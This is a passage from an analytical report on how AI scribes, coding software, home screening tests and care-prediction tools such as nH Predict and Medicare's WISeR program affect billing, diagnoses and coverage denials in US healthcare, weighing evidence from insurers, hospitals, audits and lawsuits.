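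The paper's introduction and conclusion treat the extra complex visits as care that doctors really delivered, with no increase in coding intensity. The results section is more cautious, and the researchers had not yet analysed the full medical records, which might settle the matter. Three complex visits out of five or six extra ones is about the usual proportion, since 53% to 73% of returning patients' visits at Trilliant's six systems were at the complex levels in 2024. The doctors may therefore have seen more patients of the same kind. But even if all six extra visits were at the top level for returning patients, they would add only about 17 work RVUs, so roughly half of the gain must have come from something else, such as procedures or higher codes on other services. Abridge gave the researchers administrative support.

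These studies make it likely that scribes raise clinic revenue a little, partly through extra visits, but they don't support the claim that scribes alone cause a large jump in visit levels. *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (Peterson Health Technology Institute, 2026) describes a January 2026 workshop with insurers, hospitals and vendors. Afterward, Caroline Pearson, who heads the institute, went further than the studies, saying that investors, insurers and healthcare providers had privately agreed that scribes were increasing coding intensity (Advisory Board, 2026). The providers' agreement is useful testimony because they had no obvious reason to concede the point. Pearson also told Axios that good data did not yet exist for 2025, the year of widespread adoption.

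### What insurers found in hospital bills

The largest estimates come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, and its data partner, Blue Health Intelligence. Wennberg and colleagues analysed the member plans' claims for hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, the share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% in the other hospitals. The fast-growing group started with a lower share, so some of its growth may have been catching up.

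Their main example is anemia from blood loss after childbirth. They grouped maternity hospitals by how much each one's use of this diagnosis had grown and checked how many patients received a blood transfusion.

| Hospitals | Anemia diagnosis, early 2022 | Anemia diagnosis, early 2025 | Transfusion, early 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the diagnosis grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
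| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The diagnosis columns differ partly because the researchers chose the top-row hospitals for their large increase in diagnoses. The transfusion figures are more informative, because for every 1,000 births these hospitals recorded 83 more cases of anemia but gave only four more transfusions. A rise in their anemia rate from 4% to about 8% would only have brought them level with other hospitals, and could well reflect cases they used to miss, but the further rise to 12.3% is harder to explain that way.

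One Blue Cross plan then audited maternity charts at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria for anemia. This is the best evidence of upcoding in the dispute, but the insurer chose an extreme case and used its own obstetrician. The brief omits the number of charts and the criteria, and it doesn't establish that the hospital system used AI. Wennberg and colleagues had no data on which hospitals used which software, and they infer a link because coding intensity rose while AI tools were spreading.

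The estimate of $2.3 billion in added spending comes from a Blue Cross Blue Shield Association press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher...* It is the sum of $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care that "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding. The press release shows no calculation, and Wennberg and colleagues analysed only inpatient claims, so the outpatient estimate has no published analysis behind it. Their figure for the anemia diagnosis is $22 million.

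In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association published a narrower estimate of $942 million in added costs for its member plans between 2023 and 2025. About 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses that moved hospital stays into a higher-paying tier, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026). Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, told reporters that "there may be an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding was more likely, as Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*.

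### Fuller records, new rules or upcoding

Hospitals reply that the insurers have mistaken better record-keeping for worse billing practices. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) quotes Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association, whose members run hospital finances. He says doctors often treat anemia after childbirth with iron, medication or observation, so the lack of a transfusion doesn't invalidate the diagnosis. He is right, and his point considerably weakens the transfusion comparison but not the chart audit, which tested the diagnosis itself.

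The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that patients really are sicker, because the population is aging and simpler cases have moved out of hospital. It cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick a hospital's patients are. But hospitals derive this index from the payment groups they bill, so more intense coding raises it even if patients are no sicker. Aging is also too gradual to explain why one diagnosis tripled within three years among women giving birth. The association adds that clinicians remain legally responsible for accurate codes. This is true, but it doesn't show how carefully they check a draft.

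Changes in the coding rules explain part of the rise in clinic visit levels. Until 2021, the level depended heavily on how much history and examination the doctor wrote down. Since then it has depended on medical decision-making or total time, which made higher levels easier to justify for many ordinary visits. Any comparison between 2018 and 2024 includes this change. Trilliant also compared 2021 with 2024, both under the new rules, and found that high-level visits by returning patients had increased in every category of diagnosis. That finding weakens the rule change as an explanation but doesn't eliminate it, because doctors may have taken a few years to adjust. A similar change in 2023 could distort studies of doctors' fees for hospital and emergency visits, but it did not alter the payment groups that Blue Health Intelligence examined.

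Trilliant considers fraud unlikely because it would take a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. This argument is weak because hospitals that buy similar products for similar reasons can all start billing at higher levels without coordinating, and a code can be unsupported without anyone intending to cheat. Trilliant's better argument is that doctors used to undercode, partly because they feared the False Claims Act, the law behind Practice Fusion's civil settlement. Its research chief, Allison Oakes, concedes in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that there is no hard evidence either way. She also says that even accurate coding can turn a $100 visit into a $130 visit without changing the patient's treatment.

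Most of this evidence comes from organisations with money at stake. Blue Cross plans pay the bills, Trilliant's main customers are hospitals, and both hospital associations represent the hospitals that send the bills. UCSF runs clinics that earn more from higher billing codes, but its study reported a small effect and did not identify the cause.

Different explanations are probably true in different places. Rule changes and fuller notes probably account for much of the rise in clinic billing. At the audited hospital system, most of the anemia diagnoses in the sample seem to have been wrong. Hospital coding was becoming more intense long before generative AI, as federal inspectors found for Medicare stays between 2014 and 2019, so software may have sped up an existing practice.

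### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could start by checking whether treatment increased along with diagnoses, provided they count everything a doctor might do about a diagnosis. For anemia, that would include transfusions, iron infusions, prescriptions and repeat blood tests. If none of these increased, the main remaining explanations would be undertreatment or upcoding.

When hospitals adopt the software at different times, researchers can test whether it is responsible. If anemia diagnoses jump at each hospital in the month its coding tool goes live, and stay flat at hospitals still waiting, the tool is very probably the cause. This comparison requires adoption dates, which Blue Health Intelligence lacked, and it would still not show whether the added diagnoses are correct.

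Someone has to read charts to tell whether a tool only corrects undercoding. A good audit would sample visits from before and after adoption, use reviewers independent of both the insurer and the hospital, and count codes that were too low as well as too high. If the tool only corrects undercoding, codes that are too low should become less common, and codes that are too high should not become more common. Dai and colleagues also propose randomly comparing the audio with the signed note, which would catch a COPD diagnosis that nobody had discussed.

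Trilliant argues that insurers who suspect fraud can already check for it because scribes create a record of every visit, but that record may no longer exist when an insurer asks for it. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied kept recordings and transcripts for 30 days, and GAO notes that some tools may not store them at all. An insurer that questions a bill three months later would then have only the note, which is the document in dispute. In its review, which is a summary for policymakers and not an audit, GAO also found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy and called the overall effect on spending uncertain.

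### Insurers' automatic downcoding

Some insurers already downcode claims, meaning they pay them at a lower level than the one the doctor billed. In October 2025, according to Dai and colleagues, Cigna began automatically reducing many level-4 and level-5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Aetna Better Health has introduced similar reviews. The Advisory Board reports that many insurers now pick out "outlier" bills at these levels and pay them one level lower, for an average difference of about $50 a visit.

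The American Hospital Association objects that insurers often do this without looking at the medical record and often reverse the decision when the doctor appeals. It also accuses them of inconsistency, since some of the same companies describe their members as sicker under risk adjustment, which pays an insurer more for members with costlier recorded diagnoses. That criticism is fair, but it has no bearing on whether a particular hospital bill is accurate.

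A more basic flaw of automatic downcoding is that a claim doesn't show whether the visit was complex. A rule that targets doctors with unusually many high-level visits will penalise those who treat unusually sick patients and miss those who pad a few bills but stay near the average. Downcoding also gives every doctor a new reason to buy a scribe, because a thorough note is the best support for an appeal. The scribe's vendor can therefore gain from insurers' downcoding as well as from doctors' higher billing.

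Clinics without scribes may lose the most. Dai and colleagues warn that if insurers respond to higher billing codes by cutting their basic rates, late adopters will be paid the lower rates without having had the extra revenue. Late adopters are likely to include small practices and clinics for poorer patients. The UCSF data end six months before Cigna's policy began, so they can't show how much of the gain has survived.

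### Effects on later care

Billing diagnoses also become part of the patient's medical history. Suppose a hospital records anemia from blood loss for a woman whose hemoglobin was only slightly low after giving birth. In her next pregnancy, a new obstetrician may take the entry to mean she bled heavily, order extra tests and advise against the birth she had planned. If her doctor uses a scribe that draws on existing diagnoses, the anemia may reappear in new notes, and each repetition makes it look better established.

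Fuller notes can also improve later care. A doctor who sees the COPD in the record may treat it earlier, and Dai and colleagues think this could improve outcomes. Evidence of benefit or harm to patients is thin. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that scribes' mistakes can be hard to detect and can lead to medical errors. GAO lists patient harm as a possible result of inaccurate notes but doesn't estimate how often it happens.

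Vendors test for invented content. Abridge, for example, uses a second model to compare each draft with the transcript, and in the company's own tests it caught 97% of unsupported statements. But a diagnosis mentioned only in passing would get through this check because it is in the transcript, even if the doctor never assessed it. The clinician who signs the note has to catch it, and clinicians quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* say that billing requirements and productivity incentives affect how they organise and review these drafts.

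## Tests and chart searches that find diagnoses for Medicare insurers

Insurers complain about hospitals' higher bills, but they earn more themselves when their Medicare Advantage patients look sicker. In this part of Medicare, the government pays private insurers for each member they cover. The program enrolled about 34.9 million people in 2025, or 55% of those eligible, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. Insurers find extra diagnoses with quick tests in members' homes and with software that searches old medical records.

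### How one diagnosis raises the payment

If Medicare paid the same amount for everyone, insurers would lose money on sick people and try to avoid them, so risk adjustment raises the payment for members with costlier diagnoses. Each member has a risk score, which is about 1 for a typical person, as ThinkAdvisor (2026) explains. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage* (2024), an audit by the health department's inspector general, gives the formula:

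payment = base rate × risk score,

where the risk score is the sum of points for the member's age and other circumstances and points for each group of diagnoses.

Suppose the base rate is $12,500 a year and a man in his seventies has a score of 0.80. A nurse then finds signs of peripheral artery disease (PAD), a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. Under the formula Medicare used until 2023, that diagnosis added 0.288 to the scores of most people his age who lived at home.

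| | Before the diagnosis | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.80 | 1.088 |
| Yearly payment | $10,000 | $13,600 |

The base rate and starting score are invented, but the $3,600 gain matches the estimate in the Lown Institute's *How one Medicare Advantage insurer made billions from overdiagnosis*. Medicare cuts every score by 5.9% to offset insurers' heavier coding, which would take about $200 off the gain. The diagnosis raises the payment only for the following year, so the insurer needs someone to record it again every year.

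Medicare bases the points for each diagnosis on what patients with that diagnosis cost in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. Doctors there often look for PAD because a patient has symptoms. A person whose only sign of PAD is a screening result will probably cost less than those patients, and the insurer can keep the difference or spend it on extra benefits that attract members.

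### How QuantaFlo works and who bought it

QuantaFlo, made by the California company Semler Scientific, is a test for PAD that takes about four minutes. A clip shines infrared light into each index finger and big toe in turn. Blood cells scatter the light, a sensor detects the light that returns, and software turns the signal into a measure of blood flow. The standard test, the ankle-brachial index (ABI), compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm. It takes about 15 minutes and requires a trained technician, whereas a nurse can run QuantaFlo in a patient's home.

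Insurers send nurses to members' homes for health assessments, which take about an hour and usually include no treatment. Mathews, Weaver and colleagues investigated these visits for The Wall Street Journal. One nurse who had worked for HouseCalls, UnitedHealth's home-visit program, described warming patients' big toes before testing them for PAD. From 2019 to 2021, each visit brought insurers an average of $1,818 in extra payments, for a total of about $15 billion.

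Semler charged a fixed monthly fee or a fee per test, so it took no share of what a diagnosis brought in. But its sales depended on customers who profited from diagnoses. In 2023, two large health companies and their affiliated plans supplied 71% of its $68.2 million revenue. In a study of 192,500 people tested through HouseCalls between 2017 and 2019, 27.7% had a positive result. If an insurer recorded a new diagnosis for each person who tested positive, and each diagnosis was worth $3,600 a year, the average test would have been worth about $1,000 a year.

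### Accuracy in people without symptoms

The HouseCalls study is the best evidence that QuantaFlo measures something relevant to health. It found that people with positive results were more likely to die within a year and to have serious heart or leg artery problems within two years. But a test can predict poor health without correctly diagnosing PAD, since poor blood flow to the toes can have other causes.

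To measure accuracy, researchers have to compare the test result with a scan. A study of 180 patients used ultrasound and found QuantaFlo more sensitive than the ABI and about as specific. The study was small and was not published in a peer-reviewed journal. Some of its patients came from specialist practices, where symptoms are more common than among patients seen in home visits.

The number of positive results is also a reason for doubt. US surveys using the ABI have found PAD in roughly 15% of people aged 70 or over. If 15% of the HouseCalls group had it, even a test that caught every case would have been right about only 54% of the 27.7% it flagged (15 ÷ 27.7). The true share with PAD may have been higher, because the ABI misses some cases and home visits may reach sicker people. Still, the positive rate was 12% in an early study at 19 medical practices but 31% among 226,565 patients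 tested in 2017, and this wide range is hard to interpret without scans.

In 2024, the health news outlet STAT investigated UnitedHealth's use of the device. Awesome Capital's *Little Device That Made UnitedHealth Billions* (2024) reports that doctors told STAT false positives had worried patients and had probably led to unneeded treatment. In *How UnitedHealth turned a questionable artery-screening program into a gold mine*, doctors whose practices UnitedHealth had bought described hours of training on documenting illnesses. Part of their pay depended on how many chronic diagnoses they submitted. These accounts describe pressure and likely harm, but they don't establish how many patients had unneeded treatment.

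### What the Semler settlement covered

In September 2025 Semler agreed to pay $29.75 million, and its former distributor, Bard Peripheral Vascular, agreed to pay $7.2 million. The case, described in the Justice Department's *Semler Scientific Inc. and Bard Peripheral Vascular Inc. to Pay Nearly $37M*, was about bills for the test itself. Medicare pays for PAD tests under three billing codes, 93922 to 93924, and each requires an ABI. The government alleged that the companies told healthcare providers they could bill for QuantaFlo and an earlier device, FloChec, under these codes. The FDA had told Semler that the devices did not perform an ABI, and Medicare does not cover tests that use their light-based method, so under the government's theory a bill was false even if the test result was correct.

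The claims went to Medicare Part B, which pays for doctors' services in traditional Medicare, according to whistleblower.law's *$37 Million False Claims Act Settlement against Semler Scientific and Bard* (2025). The settlement therefore did not resolve whether insurers had collected money for false PAD diagnoses. Bard admitted some of the allegations, but no court has found either company liable. The two whistleblowers in the case also sued UnitedHealth, and that suit was still pending in October 2025, according to Orr's *Whistleblower Suit Against UnitedHealth Continues After Semler, Bard Settle Related Cases* (2025).

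### Sales after Medicare stopped paying more

In spring 2023 Medicare decided to remove peripheral artery disease without complications from the payment formula over three years. A diagnosis recorded in 2024 earned an insurer about a third of the former amount, and one recorded in 2025 earned nothing. Semler Scientific (2023) replied to the decision that screening was still in the best interest of patients at risk.

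Semler's revenue fell to $12.4 million in the last quarter of 2024, 18% less than a year earlier. BitcoinMiningStock's *Semler Scientific, Inc. Q4 FY2024 Earnings Call* attributes the drop partly to Medicare's decision. Semler expected more pressure on revenue in 2025, according to Quartr's *Semler Scientific (SMLR) Q4 2024 earnings summary*. Its profit nearly doubled in 2024, but only because it had bought bitcoin. UnitedHealth's lawyer told Senate staff that the insurer stopped using the device after the rule change, according to Becker's *Senate finds UnitedHealth used 'aggressive strategies' in Medicare Advantage*.

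PAD was as dangerous after the change as before it, so the fall in sales suggests that some buyers had wanted the payment more than the information. Sales may also have fallen because press scrutiny grew in the same period and insurers had less money to spend on finding a disease that no longer raised their payments.

Medicare removed dementia from the formula in 2014, partly over concerns about upcoding, and restored it in 2020. New dementia diagnoses in Medicare Advantage then rose by 11.5% relative to traditional Medicare, according to research cited in *Grassley Report Details UnitedHealth's Record of Appearing to Game the Medicare Advantage System*, from the office of Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

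### Software that searches old records

In a chart search, software or a human coder checks a member's existing notes, prescriptions and laboratory results for diseases that nobody has reported for payment. If a member is prescribed insulin but has no diabetes code, for instance, someone probably forgot the code. The insurer may then add the diagnosis itself or ask the doctor to add it. Unlike an AI scribe, a chart search can go back to a note months after the visit.

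These searches can correct real omissions, but insurers, like hospitals that buy coding software, have little financial reason to also look for codes that the chart doesn't support.

Kaiser Permanente, which combines insurance plans with affiliated medical groups, agreed in January 2026 to pay $556 million to resolve allegations of this practice. According to the Justice Department's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that from 2009 to 2018 Kaiser searched patients' histories for unreported diagnoses, then sent queries urging doctors to add them to the notes of past visits, sometimes more than a year afterwards. Kaiser also allegedly set targets for doctors and clinics, linked bonuses to them, and continued despite warnings from its own doctors and compliance auditors.

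Medicare counts an outpatient diagnosis only if it required or affected care at a face-to-face visit. Suppose a woman sees her doctor in March about a sprained wrist. In November, software finds an old mention of an irregular heartbeat, and the doctor adds it to the March note. She may well have the condition, but the doctor did not deal with it in March, so the insurer can't use that visit to claim payment for it. The allegations against Kaiser therefore don't imply that all the added diagnoses were medically wrong. Kaiser did not admit liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations for $556 Million* (2026).

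### Other actions against insurers

Bass, Berry & Sims' *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Settle Medicare Risk Adjustment Fraud Case for $556 Million* calls the settlement the largest of its kind. The table compares it with other recent cases, including two that the American Hospital Association cites in accusing insurers of upcoding.

| Company | Allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser affiliates | Pressing doctors to add diagnoses after visits | Settled in 2026 for $556 million |
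| Aetna | Upcoding | Settled in 2026 for $117.7 million |
| Independent Health | Submitting unsupported diagnoses | Settled in 2024 for about $100 million |
| Cigna | Misusing chart reviews and home assessments | Settled in 2023 for $172 million |
| UnitedHealth, federal case | Adding codes from charts while ignoring evidence of overpayment | Court-appointed reviewer sided with UnitedHealth |
| UnitedHealthcare, Massachusetts case | Overcharging the state's Medicaid program by $100 million | State sued in May 2026 |

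The Independent Health case comes closest to that of a vendor with a commercial stake. Independent Health's subsidiary DxID searched charts for insurers and, according to the government's complaint, took a share of the added payments as its fee.

The federal government claimed more than $2 billion from UnitedHealth for alleged Medicare Advantage overpayments, but Suzanne Segal, the special master who reviewed the evidence for the court, found that it had not proved any overpayment. "A mere possibility of an overpayment is not enough," she wrote, according to KFF Health News' *UnitedHealth Wins Ruling Over $2B in Alleged Medicare Advantage Overpayments*. Her recommendation was not a final judgment, and Grassley's office still described the suit as ongoing in January 2026. In Medicare's audit for 2011, UnitedHealthcare had the lowest rate of unconfirmed diagnoses among five large insurers,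 according to KFF Health News' *Watchdog Calls for Tighter Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Home Visits*.

Grassley's staff reached a harsher view after reading more than 50,000 pages of UnitedHealth documents. They described a large workforce devoted to capturing diagnoses, and Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Used 'Aggressive' Medicare Strategy* (2026) says artificial intelligence augmented that workforce. In one of the staff's examples, the software filled in a diagnosis of alcohol dependence by default, and the diagnosis could stay in the patient's record permanently if the doctor did not correct it. The staff report did not accuse UnitedHealth of misconduct, and the company told Healthcare Dive that its programs comply with Medicare's requirements.

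### How much extra Medicare pays

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare, a difference of 14%. It attributes $22 billion of this to coding. Most of the rest, $57 billion, comes from favorable selection, meaning that the people who join tend to cost less than their risk scores predict even before the insurer does anything. (The two add up to slightly more than the total because other factors save about $3 billion.)

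Like any measure of coding intensity, the $22 billion reflects accurate diagnoses as well as upcoding. MedPAC projects that Medicare Advantage enrollees' risk scores will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, and about 4% higher after the 5.9% cut. For 2025, it projected a total difference of 20%. MedPAC attributes much of the decline to the new formula, which dropped uncomplicated PAD.

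Insurers dispute even the lower estimate. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) cites an analysis in which Medicare officials estimated the coding gap at 1.5% to 2%. If that is comparable with MedPAC's 4%, the extra cost would be roughly $8 billion to $11 billion.

### Whether the added diagnoses led to treatment

Insurers say that home visits and chart reviews find disease early and help coordinate care. This is plausible for peripheral artery disease (PAD), because people with PAD have a higher risk of heart attack and stroke, and doctors can offer them statins and help with stopping smoking. In a large Danish trial, men invited to screening for PAD, high blood pressure and enlarged abdominal arteries had a 7% lower death rate over about four years than men who weren't invited. The trial included an offer of treatment as well as screening, and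 it can't show how much of the reduction came from finding PAD. In 2018 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, judged the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against PAD screening in people without symptoms.

The inspector general's audit comes closest to showing whether insurers' members got such care. HHS OIG looked for diagnoses from 2022 that appeared only in a health assessment, or in a chart review linked to one, and in no other record of a visit, test, procedure or supply that year. It found that 1.7 million people, about 18% of the roughly 9.3 million whose assessments it analysed, had at least one such diagnosis that raised the insurer's payment. These diagnoses brought insurers an estimated $7.5 billion in 2023. Vascular disease, the group that included PAD, brought in the most, at $967 million, or about $3,600 for each of some 270,000 people.

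For 19,028 of the 1.7 million people, the assessment was the only record of any care that year. One insurer, which KFF Health News identifies as UnitedHealthcare, covered 28% of members but received about two thirds of the payments from home assessments and linked chart reviews.

The 18% is not the share of new diagnoses that went untreated, because some of the diagnoses were probably old and the audit did not count how many new ones led to care. The audit may also have missed some treatment, since insurers' records can be incomplete, some members use veterans' hospitals, and a man who kept taking a statin without seeing his doctor might leave no record. But these gaps would have to be very large to explain most of the 1.7 million cases, particularly for serious conditions such as heart failure. If the diagnoses were right, many people probably missed care they needed, and if they were wrong,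 Medicare paid for diseases that people didn't have.

UnitedHealth called the audit's conclusions inaccurate and later paid FTI Consulting to review 200 random HouseCalls visits from 2025. Nearly 97% of the diagnoses had support in the medical record, according to Becker's *UnitedHealth*. This is decent evidence against widespread invention of codes. However, FTI did not check whether the diagnoses were clinically correct, as Payer Perspectives' *UHC's HouseCalls Report Shows Medical Record Support but Ignores Central Question* points out. A false positive from a toe test would pass this review if the nurse had recorded it properly.

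HHS OIG proposed that Medicare either stop paying for diagnoses found only in home assessments or pay only when the record shows that the insurer connected the patient with appropriate care. The second option would reward the early detection that insurers say they provide. Medicare rejected the recommendation, partly because HHS OIG had not checked medical records in its audit, and HHS OIG still lists the recommendation as unimplemented.

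## Software that gains when care is refused: nH Predict and Medicare's WISeR program

Medicare pays Medicare Advantage insurers per member, not per treatment. These payments rise with the diagnoses the insurers record, but insurers can also gain by spending less on care. Their main tool for limiting spending is prior authorization, in which a payer decides, before a patient receives care, whether to pay for it. During a long stay in a nursing facility, the insurer also decides when to stop paying.

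Vendors now sell software for both decisions. A vendor has a stake in refusals if it belongs to the insurer, as with nH Predict, or if it earns a share of the savings from refusals, as in WISeR, a trial program in traditional Medicare. Either stake works like the negative payment weight in the earlier threshold example, which left some people without treatment that would have helped them.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

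After a stroke or a broken hip, many older people need weeks of nursing and physical therapy, known as post-acute care. The company naviHealth developed nH Predict to estimate how much of this care each patient will need. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020. Other insurers, including Humana, have also used the tool.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman described nH Predict for STAT in *Denied by AI* (2023). Its inputs include the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. The software compares the patient with similar people in a database of about six million and produces a report estimating the patient's care needs, length of stay and discharge date.

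Such an estimate can help a family prepare for a patient's return home. But the software learns from how long earlier patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to. Some past stays were probably too long, because traditional Medicare pays nursing facilities by the day. Others may have been too short because an insurer stopped paying. Even a perfect estimate of the average stay would be too short for many patients. A forecast made on arrival also can't account for an infection in the second week.

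Ross and Herman reported on Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. The software predicted that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, which used naviHealth's services, stopped paying on day 17, when she was still in severe pain and couldn't dress herself or use the bathroom alone. More than a year later, a Medicare appeals judge ruled that the insurer owed her for over three more weeks of care.

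### Pressure to keep to the prediction

A prediction does more harm when staff can't deviate from it. In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023), Ross and Herman reported that naviHealth had told its case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, then tightened the target to 1% in 2023. Former employees said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal.

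For a predicted stay of 17 days, a 1% margin is about four hours. Nobody can forecast a recovery that precisely, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients, with quick recoveries offsetting slow ones. But a case manager whose patients are sicker than the software assumes must either end some stays early or miss the target.

UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and caregivers what support a patient may need, and says physicians decide on coverage using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. That may be true, but even if a physician signs every denial, case managers working to a target can influence which stays come up for denial and when.

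Medicare has since restricted this use of predictions. Since January 2024, its rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to apply traditional Medicare's coverage criteria to post-acute care. In guidance issued that February, Medicare officials said an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but can't end coverage on the prediction alone and has to assess the patient's actual condition.

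### Denial rates in the Senate report

In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care requests rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

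The timing fits the purchase of naviHealth, but the figures don't measure the effect of nH Predict. They don't separate decisions in which staff used the tool from those in which they didn't, and deciding whether to admit a patient is different from deciding when a stay should end. UnitedHealthcare also relaxed some reviews early in the pandemic, which may have made 2020 an unusually low starting point. That can't explain the ninefold rise for nursing facilities, which is measured from 2019.

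The Senate staff also found that a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such a model to correct its mistakes early, or to concentrate denials on people unlikely to object. The staff did not show that the company used one for either purpose. UnitedHealth said the report misrepresented its practices and ignored Medicare's demand for closer scrutiny of post-acute care.

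### The Lokken lawsuit and the 90% error rate

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to a lawsuit that his estate and other plaintiffs filed in November 2023, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing facility after 19 days of physical therapy, although he was still very weak. His family paid about $150,000 for his care before he died the following year. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment and knew the software had a 90% error rate.

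The 90% figure comes from the complaint's allegation that patients who appealed a denial won more than 90% of the time. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of members appeal. That rate may be too low for this kind of care, since the health research group KFF found that patients or doctors appeal roughly one in ten prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage. The table applies a 90% success rate to 10,000 denials at both appeal rates.

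| | 0.2% appeal | 10% appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Denials appealed | 20 | 1,000 |
| Denials reversed | 18 | 900 |
| Share of all denials that were wrong, if every unappealed denial was right | 0.18% | 9% |
| Share of all denials that were wrong, if every unappealed denial was wrong | 99.98% | 99% |

The success rate on appeal is therefore almost useless for judging the other denials. Patients and doctors probably appeal when they have a strong case, which would make the overall error rate lower than 90%. But people who are ill, confused or alone may not appeal even a plainly wrong decision. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, since the doctor may have sent more records with the appeal. None of these figures measures the software's own error, which would be the difference between the days it predicted and the days patients needed.

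Having independent clinicians review a random sample of all denials would give a better estimate. HHS OIG did this in 2022 for prior authorization denials at 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covered many services and did not test nH Predict specifically, but 13% is a more plausible starting point than 90%. Even at that rate, insurers would be refusing a large number of patients care that Medicare covers.

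In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim of the federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could consider whether the company had kept that promise without ruling on Medicare's coverage standards. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence and was apparently still unresolved in late 2026.

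### How WISeR works

WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, brings prior authorization for selected services to traditional Medicare, which has rarely used it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, launched the program in January 2026 and plans to continue it through 2031. A different technology company reviews requests in each of six states: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

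The list includes steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, some operations on arthritic knees and, in some of the states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a doctor can ask for approval first or provide the service and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company should normally answer a request within three days, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. Software can help approve a request, but a clinician must review every denial.

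A doctor whose request is rejected can resubmit it as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician at the company. The doctor can also provide the treatment anyway, submit a claim that Medicare will deny, and appeal. An appeal is possible only after the patient has received the service, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *CMS launches WISeR Model* (2026). The doctor must warn the patient beforehand that Medicare may not pay.

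### What a company earns from one denial

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the payment for a denied request:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare recently paid in the area for a visit that included the service, excluding the patient's share. The discount removes savings Medicare would have made anyway. It equals the share of claims for that service that Medicare's ordinary contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier depends on the company's score for measures such as accuracy and speed.

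Suppose Virtix denies a request for a nerve stimulator. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) puts the average Medicare payment for stimulator services at $17,200 in 2024. This example uses that average as a stand-in for the benchmark and applies a 3% discount, an illustrative figure from CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025).

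| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | $17,200 |
| After the 3% discount | $16,684 |
| 25% of that, the payment with a quality score of 85% or more | $4,171 |
| Payment with a score of 60% to 84% (multiplier 95%) | $3,962 |
| Payment with a score below 60% (multiplier 90%) | $3,754 |
| Payment if the company approves the request | $0 |
| Payment if the denial is later reversed | $0 |

A company gets no payment for a denial if it approves a resubmission within 120 days, or if the doctor provides the service and wins an appeal. If CMS has already paid the company when the appeal succeeds, it takes the money back. CMS pays only once for repeated denials of the same request within 120 days, and the company bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, these rules encourage the company to get the first decision right.

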